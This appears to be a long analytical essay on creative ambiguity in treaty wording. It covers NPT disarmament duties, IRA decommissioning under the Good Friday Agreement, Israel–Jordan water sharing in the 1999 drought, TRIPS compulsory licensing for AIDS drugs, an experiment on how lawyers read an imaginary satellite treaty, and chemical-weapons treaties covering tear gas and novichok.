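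The treaty as a whole is not deadlocked, if deadlock means that parties stop carrying out part of an agreement because each acts on its own reading. The non-nuclear members have kept their promises through decades of disappointment over Article VI, because a country that built a bomb in protest would frighten its neighbors into doing the same and end up less safe. Inspections under Article III also continue whether or not anyone disarms. The duties to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections do not depend on the duty to negotiate disarmament. The superpowers insisted on this separation in the 1960s, and India refused to accept it.

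Article VI has come much closer to deadlock. Under New START, the United States and Russia were still reducing their deployed strategic forces, whatever they thought the article required. Now the United States will not return to a deal with Russia that excludes China, China will not negotiate until the other two have made deep cuts, and each cites its own account of what each country is obliged to do. Rivalry among the three is the main cause. A stricter text would not have ended that rivalry, but the ambiguous wording lets each government say it is honoring the treaty.

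The wider risk is that the non-nuclear members slowly lose their reasons to stay. After the 2026 conference, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the nuclear-weapon states that it was wrong to assume that others would keep their side of the bargain regardless. Her warning is plausible but hard to test, because people have made similar predictions for decades and almost no member has left. Any member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. But the members no longer have a date on which they must decide together whether to continue the treaty. The next review conference is due in 2031, and the treaty will remain in force whatever happens there.

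## The Good Friday Agreement: disarmament without a stated order of steps

The members of the NPT can disagree about Article VI for decades because no deadline forces them to act on one reading of it. The parties to the Good Friday Agreement had only a few months before they had to act on one reading of theirs. To form a government, the members of the newly elected Assembly had to decide whether a party linked to an armed group could join before the group gave up its weapons.

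The conflict had killed more than 3,500 people since the late 1960s. Unionists, who are mostly Protestant, want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, while nationalists, who are mostly Catholic, want it to join the Republic of Ireland. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) had fought to end British rule, and loyalist paramilitaries had fought to keep it. In 1998 the largest unionist party was the moderate Ulster Unionist Party (UUP), led by David Trimble, and the largest nationalist party was the Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP), also moderate. Their rivals were Ian Paisley's Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), which opposed the agreement, and Sinn Féin, the IRA's political wing, led by Gerry Adams.

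Under the agreement, Northern Ireland stays in the United Kingdom as long as most of its people want it to. Parties receive ministries in a joint executive in proportion to their seats in the Assembly, so Sinn Féin was sure to qualify for some. Britain promised to release most paramilitary prisoners within two years, have an independent commission review the police, and reduce its army's presence. The paramilitary groups were supposed to disarm, a process known as "decommissioning".

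### The words on weapons

Leahy's *The Rocky Road to Decommissioning* (2025), a study of British and Irish archives, traces the dispute to the IRA's ceasefire of August 1994. John Major's government wanted the IRA to give up some weapons before Sinn Féin could enter talks. The IRA did not think it had lost the war and took this as a demand to surrender. In February 1996 it ended the ceasefire with a bomb in London's Docklands. Tony Blair, who became prime minister in May 1997, dropped the demand, and Sinn Féin joined the talks after a second ceasefire that July.

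In the final text of April 10, 1998, the participants reaffirmed their commitment to "the total disarmament of all paramilitary organisations". They confirmed their intention to work in good faith with an independent commission and to "use any influence they may have" to achieve the decommissioning of all paramilitary arms within two years of the referendums on the agreement, "in the context of the implementation of the overall settlement".

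The referendums took place on May 22, 1998, so the target date was May 22, 2000. The negotiators set no start date. They placed the duty on the political parties, not the IRA, which did not take part in the talks. The parties had to use "any influence they may have", which is an obligation of conduct, and this wording let Sinn Féin go on claiming that it did not speak for the IRA. "In the context of" can mean either that disarmament goes on alongside the other reforms or that it depends on them.

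The rules for entering government did not mention weapons, so disarmament was not a condition for taking office. Ministers had to pledge themselves to non-violence and exclusively peaceful and democratic means. Paragraph 25 of the section on the Assembly let members exclude a minister who broke that pledge, but only by a vote with support from both communities, so unionists could not remove Sinn Féin without nationalist votes. The best legal argument unionists had was that a party whose armed allies had not given up any weapons after many months was not working in good faith.

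### What the drafts contained

The three independent chairmen of the talks, led by the former US senator George Mitchell, gave the parties a nearly complete text just after midnight on April 7. The Independent Chairmen's *Draft Paper for Discussion* (1998) included a deadline for decommissioning but left the number of years blank, and it gave no start date. A note at the end listed the time frame as still to be resolved.

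A version with a start date does survive in Mitchell's papers, which the Quill Project, an online archive of negotiations, has published. It comes from the Alliance Party, a small party that is neither unionist nor nationalist. The party's *Decommissioning* repeats most of the chairmen's section and adds that "the process of actual decommissioning" would begin "as soon as the agreement comes into force". The paper is undated but labelled Annex C. Annex A, the party's *Top Ten Issues, arising from Draft Paper* (1998), is dated April 8 and offers amendments to the chairmen's draft, so Alliance probably wrote both papers within two days of receiving that draft. The start date was only ever one party's proposal, so nobody removed it from an official text. It does not seem to have been a priority even for Alliance, whose list of ten main issues mentions decommissioning only in connection with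 releasing prisoners.

In the final agreement, the negotiators filled in the two-year period but loosened most of the other wording in the chairmen's draft. In the draft, the participants "undertake" to work with the commission, while in the final text they confirm an "intention" to do so. The negotiators also added the phrase about influence. They replaced the chairmen's description of resolving the issue as "an indispensable part of this agreement" with a reminder of paragraph 25, the clause on excluding ministers. That reminder was the section's only link between weapons and office, and unionists could not use the exclusion procedure alone.

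### The letter to Trimble

Weapons became Trimble's main complaint only on the last day. In late March, an official said at a meeting with Mitchell that the agreement would contain "something" to require decommissioning in the future, according to a British note held by PRONI (1998), the public record office in Belfast. Mitchell thought the UUP's problem was essentially political, because the party was worried about Paisley and other unionist rivals. On April 7, the British official Ted Hallett recorded in *Talks* (1998) that Trimble had "fundamental difficulties" with the section on cross-border bodies. The governments spent much of the next three days rewriting that section.

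The parties received the final text around midday on April 10. Blair's private secretary, John Holmes, described what followed in an account written three days later, *4 Extracts from final report* (1998). The UUP asked for different wording on decommissioning, and the British replied that this was impossible. Trimble's team then revolted, first over prisoners, then policing, then weapons. In a further extract, published by The National Archives, four of his senior colleagues told Blair that their biggest problem was sitting in a cabinet with Sinn Féin when the IRA had not disarmed. Blair refused to reopen the text, so his staff "concocted" a letter. They also asked President Bill Clinton to telephone Trimble. Clinton called at 10:59 a.m. Washington time, almost 4 p.m. in Belfast, according to The White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1998).

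In the letter, Blair (1998) said that if paragraph 25 proved ineffective during the Assembly's first six months, the British government would support changes to make it effective in keeping "such people" out of office. He added that "in our view" the effect of the agreement was that "the process of decommissioning should begin straight away".

Each phrase promised less than Trimble needed. Blair offered only to support a change, and the SDLP, Sinn Féin and the Irish government had agreed to none. "In our view" made the second point only the British government's opinion. The "process" of decommissioning could begin with a conversation between the IRA and the commission. "Should" can express an obligation, an expectation or a hope. Blair did not write that Sinn Féin had to stay out of government until the IRA disarmed. Holmes's description of the letter mentions only the first point, which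 suggests that the British did not yet see how much Trimble would rely on the second.

The letter also could not change what the other parties had accepted. Even in a dispute over a treaty, it would not have counted as context under the Vienna rules, because the other parties had never agreed to it. David Donoghue, an Irish official at the talks, later wrote that the letter had no legal standing. The letter resembles the American promise to King Hussein before the vote on Resolution 242. In both cases, a mediator privately assured one party that an ambiguous text meant what that party wanted it to mean.

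Trimble accepted the agreement that afternoon, although one of his negotiators, Jeffrey Donaldson, had walked out. The party leaders voted, with Sinn Féin abstaining, but did not sign anything, as a historian pointed out in a letter to the London Review of Books.

### How each side acted on its reading

Both sides made their readings public before the referendums. On April 30 the IRA issued a statement that praised Sinn Féin's efforts but ruled out decommissioning. The Irish Times' *SF must take whole deal, says Blair* reports that Trimble denounced the statement and Blair played it down. In The Irish Times' *Blair's view on weapons divides Trimble, McLaughlin*, Trimble argued that a quarter of the two years would have passed before any executive took office. If "actual decommissioning" had not happened by then, he said, nobody could claim that the parties linked to paramilitaries had cooperated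 fully.

Blair meanwhile gave unionist voters assurances that went beyond the agreement's text. According to Dixon's *Creatively Ambiguous*, Blair published handwritten pledges two days before the vote, including one that people who used or threatened violence would be "excluded from the government of Northern Ireland". The agreement won 71 percent of the vote in Northern Ireland. Dixon cites polls in which most Protestants and most Catholics believed that decommissioning had to come before Sinn Féin entered government or prisoners went free.

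The new Assembly chose Trimble as first minister in July 1998, but he refused to form an executive with Sinn Féin until the IRA began to disarm. Sinn Féin replied that the agreement required an executive soon and decommissioning only by May 2000. BICC, a German research institute, sums up the two positions as "no guns, no government" and "no surrender". Each side could cite the text, and the deadlock left Northern Ireland without an executive until December 1999.

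The two governments tried several orders of steps. In their Hillsborough Declaration of April 1, 1999, they proposed that the parties nominate ministers, that paramilitary groups put some weapons beyond use within a month, and that Britain then hand over power. Sinn Féin rejected this, and Adams insisted that his party could not deliver IRA weapons "no matter how this is presented", according to The Irish Times' *Adams insists Sinn Fein cannot deliver IRA decommissioning*. His claim was partly a bargaining position, but Irish state papers reported by RTÉ include a message in which the IRA said decommissioning needed a two-thirds vote at a convention of its members.

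The rejection exasperated Blair. RTÉ's *Decommissioning a 'collective act of reconciliation'* reports from the same archives that he told the Irish prime minister, Bertie Ahern, that the ambiguity about decommissioning had been "deliberate, to get us over the hump a year ago". This is unusually direct evidence that the ambiguity was intended. Blair saw the Hillsborough plan as a way around it.

In July the governments proposed the reverse order, with the executive formed first and disarmament starting shortly afterward, and this time the UUP refused. Mitchell returned that fall to mediate. On November 17 the IRA agreed to appoint a representative to the commission, and ten days later the UUP's ruling council voted 480 to 349 to enter government. Power passed to the executive on December 2, 1999. Trimble had accepted Sinn Féin's order of steps, but he promised his party a review in February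 and wrote a resignation letter to use if the IRA had not started disarming by then.

**Suspension and the missed target, 2000.** Trimble had set the February deadline himself. It had no basis in the agreement, whose target for disarmament was three months later. The IRA did nothing to meet Trimble's deadline, and on February 11 the British government suspended the executive before he could resign. The suspension in effect enforced the unionist reading of the agreement, and republicans complained that Britain was rewriting it.

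On May 6 the IRA promised to put its arms "completely and verifiably" beyond use and to let foreign inspectors visit some of its dumps. The original target date, May 22, passed with no weapons decommissioned. By the time the executive returned on May 30, the governments had set a new date of June 2001. Sinn Féin could no longer argue that the original date had not arrived, so it stressed the context instead, pointing out that Britain had not kept its own promises on the army and the police.

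**The first IRA acts, 2001 and 2002.** Trimble resigned on July 1, 2001, again holding that Sinn Féin could not stay in office while the IRA kept all its weapons. In August the IRA agreed with the commission on a method of decommissioning, but withdrew the offer after the UUP dismissed it as inadequate. The remaining UUP ministers announced their resignations on October 18. Five days later, according to the chronology kept by CAIN, an archive at Ulster University, the IRA announced that it had begun to decommission. Trimble returned to office, and the IRA carried out a second act of decommissioning in April 2002.

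Police then raided Sinn Féin's offices at the Assembly in an investigation into IRA spying, and Britain suspended the executive again on October 14, 2002. By this point, the unionist demand that the IRA stop operating altogether had replaced the order of steps as the main dispute. Blair demanded "acts of completion" in a speech in Belfast that week. Republicans replied that the IRA had already done more than the agreement required of it.

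In October 2003 the IRA carried out a third act of disarmament as part of a planned sequence to restore the executive. Trimble found the commission's report too vague and halted the sequence. In an election a month later, the DUP overtook the UUP and Sinn Féin overtook the SDLP.

The governments' next plan, in December 2004, left very little open. The British and Irish Governments (2004) gave the DUP and Sinn Féin a timetable that began with statements at fixed hours on December 8. The IRA would finish disarming by the end of the month, a shadow Assembly would meet in January, and the executive would take office in March. The DUP also wanted photographs of the destroyed weapons. The IRA refused, and republicans took Paisley's public call for it to wear "sackcloth and ashes" as a sign that the pictures were meant to humiliate them.

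On July 28, 2005, the IRA ordered its members to end the armed campaign and dump their arms. On September 26 the commission reported that the IRA had put beyond use what the commission believed were "all the arms in the IRA's possession", as quoted in PBS News Hour's *Irish Republican Army Gets Rid of Weapons Arsenal* (2005). The DUP still refused to share power until Sinn Féin agreed to support the police. Paisley and Sinn Féin's Martin McGuinness took office together on May 8, 2007. By then, Northern Ireland had had a working executive for less than three of the nine years since the first Assembly met.

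### What ended the dispute

The agreement gave no one the authority to settle disputes over its meaning. Two days before it was concluded, Sinn Féin (1998) had proposed that a standing conference of the British and Irish governments consider alleged breaches and try to reach a common position on them. The final text provided for reviews but did not include this procedure. The two governments might well have disagreed, but a joint ruling in the summer of 1998 on whether disarmament had to come first would have reached the parties before they had spent a year publicly defending their own interpretations.

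The parties had an agreed fact-finder, the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning, led by the Canadian general John de Chastelain. It could establish whether the IRA had destroyed weapons, but not rule on when the IRA had to start or who could be a minister. Its foreign membership mattered to republicans because they would not hand weapons to the British. Its secrecy also mattered to them because it allowed the IRA to present each act of disarmament as a voluntary gesture.

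That secrecy caused the failure of October 2003. According to an archive at The Open University, Trimble wanted to know exactly what the IRA had destroyed, but confidentiality rules prevented de Chastelain from telling him. In 2005 the IRA let two clergymen, the Methodist Harold Good and the Catholic priest Alec Reid, watch the disarmament. They could vouch for what they had seen without publishing a picture or an inventory. Many unionists still wanted photographs, but they found it harder to accuse Good, a former Methodist president, of taking part in a deception.

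The phrase "putting arms beyond use" also helped because it avoided any suggestion of surrender, and the commission could treat it as decommissioning. Its ambiguity was useful because the commission checked what the IRA had done, so the two sides could use different names for the same event. The phrase was not enough by itself, since the governments had already used it at Hillsborough in 1999 and Sinn Féin had still said no.

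Leahy thinks parallel steps by Britain mattered most. He argues that the IRA delayed mainly because Britain was slow to remove soldiers and watchtowers and to reform the police, and that the IRA acted once Britain committed to specific reductions at the Weston Park talks in July 2001. The agreement's wording on the army was as open as its wording on weapons. Britain had promised an early return to normal security arrangements "consistent with the level of threat", under a strategy it would publish. British commanders considered the IRA's weapons part of the threat, while republicans cited the watchtowers as a reason to keep the weapons. In June 1998 General Rupert Smith, the army's commander in Northern Ireland, told Irish officials, "you'll not get me off those hills".

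Leahy overstates the case when he writes that the agreement stipulated parallel delivery. The phrase "in the context of the implementation of the overall settlement" allows that reading but sets no schedule for either side. The journalist Ed Moloney and others have defended an older, competing explanation, that republicans kept their weapons to extract concessions and gave way only after the attacks of September 11, 2001, turned American opinion against armed groups. The IRA made its offer in August 2001, before the attacks, which supports Leahy, but it withdrew the offer within days and acted only in October. The dates best fit the view of Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff, that the attacks sped up something that would have happened anyway.

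The later steps were reciprocal. According to a broadcast script held by The Open University, Britain announced within days of the IRA's July 2005 statement that it would disband the Royal Irish Regiment's locally based battalions, which had more than 3,000 soldiers. By then the IRA also had less use for its weapons. Sinn Féin was winning elections, and the IRA had become a burden to the party after a huge bank robbery in December 2004 and a murder in a Belfast bar the following month, both widely blamed on IRA members.

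The loyalist groups kept their weapons years longer, and the two largest finished disarming only in 2009 and 2010. Their delay never blocked the executive, because no party linked to them had enough seats to be entitled to a ministry. Weapons caused deadlock only where the agreement gave an armed group's political allies that right.

### Whether the ambiguity was worth it

Powell defended the wording in his 2008 memoir, *Great Hatred, Little Room*, where he called the agreement "creatively ambiguous". The governments could tell republicans that decommissioning was not required and unionists that it was essential, and he saw no other way to get both sides to accept one text. But he thought the ambiguity later became harmful and the governments then had to remove it.

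Garret FitzGerald, a former Irish prime minister, was the best-known early critic of the ambiguity. In the London Review of Books in September 1999, he called it "a trap" in which both parties had caught themselves. Trimble had relied on what FitzGerald called a flimsy piece of paper and committed himself more and more specifically to disarmament coming first. Sinn Féin could not agree to this, because the IRA had let it accept the agreement only on the understanding that disarmament would come later. FitzGerald thought the dispute had damaged trust between the UUP and the SDLP, between the two governments and the parties, and perhaps within the republican movement.

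His account supports much of Powell's case. If the IRA would have rejected disarming before a government was formed, and the UUP could not openly accept a government before disarmament, no text that set the order would have passed. Events support both points, since the IRA had gone back to war in 1996 over a similar demand, and Trimble's team nearly walked out over a text that merely left the order open. FitzGerald conceded, in The Irish Times' *North parties trapped by decommissioning ambiguity*, that the letter to Trimble had "seemed defensible" at the time because nothing else would have kept the UUP's support. He thought it would be extraordinary if Mitchell persuaded either side to move, but both moved within three months.

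A third option was a dated schedule in which disarmament, army withdrawals and the new government advanced together. The political scientists Roger Mac Ginty and John Darby, whom Leahy cites, believe that the parties could have agreed on one early. This is possible but unproven. The British army opposed a timetable for its withdrawal, and the IRA's members had not yet accepted disarmament at all. When the governments offered such schedules in 1999 and 2004, one side or the other refused. But by then the leaders were protecting public positions that they had held less firmly in April 1998.

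The agreement secured substantial gains in the meantime. The IRA never resumed its campaign, although its members continued to carry out beatings, robberies and some killings. Voters in both parts of Ireland approved a constitutional settlement that has lasted. The executive collapsed repeatedly, but these gains survived, partly because they did not depend on it.

Dixon's criticism concerns the cost to the moderate parties. He argues that Blair deceived unionist voters, never made amends, and so undermined the leaders who had taken the greatest risks. The Assembly elections fit this account:

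| Seats won (of 108) | 1998 | 2003 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UUP | 28 | 27 | 18 |
| DUP | 20 | 30 | 36 |
| SDLP | 24 | 18 | 16 |
| Sinn Féin | 18 | 24 | 28 |

The dispute over weapons hurt Trimble. The Irish Times' *History of argument over definition of decommissioning* describes how he disappointed his party several times by trusting the IRA to act. But many unionists also hated the release of prisoners and the reform of the police, on which the agreement was fairly clear. The National Interest's *The Long Spoons of Ulster* argues that Trimble's party made matters worse by using so much of its leverage on weapons that it had little left for policing. The SDLP's decline is harder to blame on the ambiguity. Sinn Féin had become respectable by giving up violence, and the governments gave it more attention because it could influence the IRA.

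Much of the damage to trust seems to have come from Blair's assurances rather than from the agreement's open wording. The agreement did not promise that disarmament would come first, but the prime minister's letter and pledges encouraged unionists to believe it would. When Sinn Féin took its ministries in December 1999, those who had believed this concluded that Blair had cheated them. Without the assurances, however, Trimble might have rejected the agreement or lost the unionist vote in the referendum, so Blair could not easily have omitted them and still had the benefits of the ambiguity.

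Trimble's UUP entered government before the IRA had given up any weapons, and it lost its lead to the DUP. The DUP waited until the IRA had disarmed completely, and so got the order of steps that Trimble had demanded.

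## How open wording fared in droughts, health emergencies and with new weapons

The parties in Northern Ireland knew that the question they had left open would come up soon, with an election and a new government. Negotiators get no such warning of droughts, epidemics or inventions. When one arrives, a clause that has caused no trouble for years can affect who gets water or medicine, or whether a new weapon is legal.

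### The drought of 1999

Israel and Jordan signed a peace treaty in October 1994, and water was the last issue they settled. They share the Jordan River and its main tributary, the Yarmouk, and both were already using nearly all their fresh water. Jordan wanted Israel to recognize its water rights. Israel feared that rights would depend on disputed factors, such as need, and that Jordan's needs would grow. *The Role of Creative Language in Addressing Political Asymmetries* (Fischhendler, Wolf and Eckstein, 2019) describes how the two sides agreed on the phrase "rightful allocations". The phrase sounded like the rights Jordan wanted, but it meant whatever amounts they wrote into the treaty, so Israel got fixed numbers.

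Israel also kept the Sea of Galilee out of the text of the *Israel-Jordan Peace Treaty*, because it denied that Jordan had any claim to the lake. The water annex says Israel delivers water to Jordan from a point on the Jordan River "directly upstream from Deganya gates", which is the southern end of the lake.

These two evasions were fairly safe because the annex specified the volumes of water involved. Each year Israel may pump 25 million cubic meters from the Yarmouk, and Jordan gets the rest. Israel may take another 20 million in winter, which it stores and returns to Jordan from the lake in summer. Israel also owes Jordan 10 million a year from desalinated springs, or from the river until the desalination plant is running.

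The negotiators left two larger matters open. They promised to "cooperate in finding sources" for a further 50 million cubic meters a year for Jordan, without naming a source or deciding who would pay. A Joint Water Committee, with three members from each country, had a year to draw up a plan. The negotiators also set no rule for sharing a shortage. Jordan bore most of the risk of a dry year on the Yarmouk, because it got only what was left after Israel took its share. The deliveries from the lake were fixed amounts, so on a literal reading Israel had to make them even in a drought. But the negotiators did not specify whether Israel still owed the summer water if the Yarmouk had been too low the previous winter to supply Israel's extra share.

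Accounts of this silence differ. Haddadin and Shamir, who had negotiated on opposite sides, suggest in *Water Conflict and Cooperation/Jordan River Basin Part II* (2003) that the delegations trusted each other. Israel had let Jordan take some of its share of the Yarmouk in dry years since 1979, and the delegations expected this to continue in peacetime. The geographer Itay Fischhendler sees the silence as more calculated. In *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution* (2008), he found that some of the treaty's deliberate ambiguities helped each government present it favorably at home, while others left room to adjust the allocations in a crisis without renegotiating the treaty.

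The first dispute was over the additional water. The committee missed its one-year deadline. Jordan wanted the water from the lake, but Israel replied that the treaty did not require this and that Jordan would have to pay the full cost. In May 1997 King Hussein and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, agreed that Israel would supply 25 to 30 million cubic meters a year until a desalination plant was ready.

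The winter of 1998–99 was extremely dry. On March 14, 1999, Israel's water commissioner, Meir Ben-Meir, told Jordanian officials in Jerusalem that Israel would have to reduce its water deliveries to Jordan. JTA reported that the proposed cut was 60 percent. Ben-Meir said the Yarmouk was at its lowest since 1908 (Kalman 1999, *Jordan rejects Israeli plan for less water, cites '94 peace treaty*). Israel had already cut its own farmers' water by a quarter. The Independent put Israel's yearly commitment at 45 million cubic meters, which must include some of the water promised in 1997. It also reported that taps in Amman were producing a trickle of gray liquid.

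Jordan rejected the cut, citing the treaty. Water was one of the few concrete benefits Jordanians had seen from peace, and King Hussein had died five weeks earlier, so his son Abdullah could hardly begin his reign by giving some of it up. JTA reported that by April 23 the governments had resolved the dispute without announcing any amounts. Haddadin and Shamir, evidently describing the same episode, write that Israel withdrew the cut and supplied Jordan's full allocation.

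When Israel tried to use the room to adjust that Fischhendler describes, it caused a diplomatic crisis. In a companion article, *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* (2008), he argues that clarifying an ambiguity becomes much more damaging when both politics and the water supply are unstable, because the parties then see more at stake than water. He also found that a dispute over an ambiguity can escalate very quickly once it passes a certain threshold.

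Still, this dispute lasted less than six weeks and the treaty survived. The fixed volumes probably helped, since Jordan could cite a specific amount. Israel also had an interest in a stable neighbor along its longest border, which INSS (2024), an Israeli research institute, still gives as a reason for water cooperation. The Joint Water Committee gave officials a place to meet, but it decides by mutual agreement, so it could not have imposed a solution.

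Zeitoun, Abdallah and colleagues (2019), in *The Yarmouk Tributary to the Jordan River I*, are much more critical of the treaty. They cite Fischhendler's finding that Israel had conceded 35 million cubic meters a year by the most extreme Israeli accounting and 245 million by the most extreme Jordanian one. They argue that the open clauses mostly favor Israel, the only one of the two countries with the equipment to capture the floodwater both may use. But the Jordanian records they use show Israel sending about 47 million cubic meters a year from the lake, more than twice the 20 million in the summer exchange.

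Zeitoun and colleagues would prefer percentages of the river's flow to fixed volumes, which are hard to deliver in dry years. This is sensible for a river that varies so much, but in 1999 it would have entitled Israel to make at least part of the cut that Jordan successfully resisted.

### AIDS drugs and the patent treaty

The two countries in the water dispute needed the same water, so they could not each act on their own reading of the agreement for long. Governments can often keep acting on their own readings of the TRIPS agreement on intellectual property, because each applies the rules in its own territory.

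The agreement took effect in 1995 and required many developing countries to protect drug patents for the first time. It also lets governments take "appropriate measures" against the "abuse" of patents and make exceptions that do not "unreasonably" conflict with a patent's normal use, but it defines none of these terms. The most important limit on patents is the compulsory license, by which a government lets someone make a patented product without the owner's consent.

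AIDS made these terms urgent. In 2000 only about one in a thousand Africans with HIV was receiving antiretroviral drugs, which could cost more than $10,000 a year. Argentine law allowed compulsory licenses against anticompetitive practices, and Brazilian law allowed them when a patent owner did not make the product locally. The United States challenged both laws at the World Trade Organization in 2000, but the governments settled before any panel ruled.

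In *Exploiting Treaty Ambiguity*, Park and Konken studied how governments turned such terms into national law between 2000 and 2012. They recorded when each country's patent law first allowed compulsory licenses on three grounds: the public interest, the owner's failure to use a patent, and an invention's dependence on someone else's patent. They used survival analysis, which estimates how soon an event happens, to relate the timing to democracy, access to HIV drugs and foreign patent ownership, controlling for factors such as income and population.

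Democracies where few patients could get the drugs tended to adopt the public-interest ground earlier. Countries with fewer patented HIV drugs on their markets were quicker to allow licenses for unused patents. The result for dependent patents is less certain because it comes from a small sample of mostly rich countries. Park and Konken conclude that governments preserve the treaty's ambiguity internationally by writing clear domestic laws. Neither side then has much reason to seek a ruling, which might rule out a reading it wants to keep.

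The study measures laws, not licenses or treatment, so it cannot show that open wording got medicine to patients. Most of the period it covers came after the Doha Declaration of November 2001, in which the World Trade Organization's members agreed that TRIPS should not prevent measures to protect public health and confirmed that each member could decide its own grounds for compulsory licenses. Many of the later laws therefore used a freedom that all the members had expressly recognized, so it is hard to tell how much the original ambiguity contributed.

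According to Park and Konken, most national compulsory licensing policies from this period were specific to HIV, so governments could not use them for other diseases. In October 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, India and South Africa asked for a broad waiver of patent rules. WTO members agreed to a waiver only in June 2022 and limited it to vaccines, which were no longer scarce by then.

### An experiment with 450 lawyers

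The drafters of these agreements knew about droughts and epidemics, but with a new technology, the parties may first have to ask whether an old rule applies to it. The political scientist Justin Key Canfil tested how lawyers answer that question in an experiment published in the journal *International Organization* in 2026, with detailed results in *Supplementary Material for Convergent Flexibility*.

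Canfil expected a general rule to extend easily to new inventions and a vague rule to let each side defend the reading it prefers. A specific rule should work well until someone invents something its drafters did not list.

The participants were 450 lawyers and law students from 62 countries. About 60 percent were still students, more than two-thirds were US citizens, and most were recruited through American law schools. They entered a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes, and the median participant spent more than two hours on a legal brief.

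The brief concerned an imaginary treaty in the year 2039. Under this Orbital Convention, each country may have up to 1,000 "restricted" satellites and any number of "permitted" ones. A country that has used up its quota invents a new satellite, and the participants had to advise on whether it was restricted. Canfil varied three things independently, which made eight versions:

- The treaty defined restricted satellites either in specific terms or in looser ones. The specific text, for example, referred to a "planetary barycenter", the center of mass around which a satellite moves, while the looser text referred to a "gravitational centerpoint".
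- The satellite was either a variation on existing models or a novel one. The novel satellite followed a path that never exactly repeats, shaped by the combined gravity of the Earth, Sun and Moon.
- The client was either a neutral registration authority or the inventing government, which called the satellite a top national priority.

Participants said whether the satellite was restricted and how confident they were. Canfil combined the answers into a seven-point scale from −3 (certainly permitted) to +3 (certainly restricted). The regression results imply these averages for participants who advised the neutral authority:

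| Treaty text | Familiar satellite | Novel satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | 2.2 | −2.0 |
| Looser | 0.6 | 1.1 |

For the familiar satellite, Canfil estimates that the specific text made readings 1.659 points more restrictive than the looser text did. For the novel satellite, the specific text made readings about 3.2 points more permissive, a shift of 4.837 points. Under the looser text, the average reading was mildly restrictive for both satellites.

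Participants advising the inventing government gave readings only 0.272 points more permissive than those advising the neutral authority, a difference that was not statistically significant. Advisers to the neutral authority tended to rely on the plain meaning of the text, while the government's advisers warned more often about the government's credibility. One wrote that other countries "will still likely view XNS [the satellite in the exercise] as restricted".

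Canfil's experiment is good evidence that an exact definition can fail when technology changes, and that lawyers will not always stretch a loose one to suit a client. It is weaker evidence about vagueness, because the looser text combined two vague provisions with two general ones, a mixture Canfil chose to make the test harder for general wording to pass. No group read a text that was only vague, so the experiment can't show the effect of vagueness alone.

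The looser text also did not make individual lawyers agree. Canfil's regression figures imply that scores varied by about 2.2 points around the average under the looser text, compared with roughly 1.4 under the specific one. With averages so close to zero and that much spread, many participants must have considered the satellite permitted. The readings converged in that the average did not depend much on the satellite or the client, but two governments reading the same general clause could easily have received opposite advice.

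The specific text failed with the novel satellite partly because Canfil deliberately left a gap there. Drafters who guessed better could have avoided it, but nobody can count on guessing well for decades.

Legal advice also differs from state behavior. A contest that rewards persuasive briefs encourages arguments that other lawyers will respect, but a government can look for a more obliging adviser or press the one it has. Before the invasion of Iraq, Britain's attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, advised on March 7, 2003, that a second Security Council resolution would be the safest legal course. Ten days later he told Parliament that the existing resolutions were enough.

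### Tear gas and the Geneva Protocol

Canfil compares two treaties on chemical weapons to show that wording also affects what states do. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". It has fewer than 350 words and does not mention tear gas.

In March 1965 it became public that American and South Vietnamese forces were using tear gas in combat, including newer and much stronger types. The United States had signed the Protocol but never ratified it. Washington argued that tear gas was more humane than bullets, and police forces everywhere used it, but many governments considered its use in war illegal. When Richard Nixon wanted to ratify the Protocol in 1969, an internal review concluded that "probably the balance of opinion" favored the stricter reading. In 1975 Gerald Ford renounced the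 first use of tear gas in war, and the United States ratified the Protocol. Canfil concludes that the general wording left American officials without a credible case for an exemption.

The wording clearly helped the critics, but governments converged less than this account suggests. They had disagreed about tear gas since at least 1930, when Britain declared that the Protocol covered it and the United States objected. The phrase "other gases" can be read two ways, because the equally official French version uses "similaires", which suggests gases like the poisonous ones. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly endorsed the broad reading, which covers tear gas, by 80 votes to 3, but 36 states abstained. Two months later Britain announced that CS, the main modern tear gas, fell outside the ban.

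The United States did not concede the legal point either. Ford renounced tear gas "as a matter of national policy" and kept exceptions for defensive uses that save lives, such as rescuing downed pilots or controlling rioting prisoners of war. The renunciation also gave up little by then, since American troops had left Vietnam two years earlier. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had held up ratification while Nixon insisted on the narrow reading, so the general wording had an effect partly because a domestic body that could block ratification cared about it.

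States settled most of the question only by adopting a more specific rule. In the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, each member promises "not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare".

### Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention is Canfil's example of a treaty that failed because it was too specific. It took effect in 1997 and runs to about 200 pages, with schedules that list toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them. The schedules did not include novichok, a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had secretly developed. On Canfil's account, other members therefore had to amend the treaty before they could accuse Russia of a violation for using novichok in Britain in 2018.

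Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose. They include all toxic chemicals and their ingredients, except those intended for permitted purposes, such as medicine or industry, in types and quantities that fit those purposes. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on living processes, however it was made. The treaty's schedules list the chemicals subject to routine declarations and inspections, but its annex on chemicals states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

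Novichok was therefore illegal as a weapon from the day the Convention took effect, and governments treated it that way. On March 4, 2018, someone used it to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Eleven days later, the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and the United States declared that any such use by a member would be a "clear violation" of the Convention. Russia denied responsibility and did not argue that the attack was legal because the poison was unlisted.

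Canfil's account of the attack is also wrong about the victims, who did not all die. The Skripals survived, as did a police officer who fell seriously ill. Only Dawn Sturgess died, in July of that year, after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Vladimir Putin must have authorized the operation. No definition could have solved the difficulty in 2018, which was proving who had carried out the attack and making Russia answer for it.

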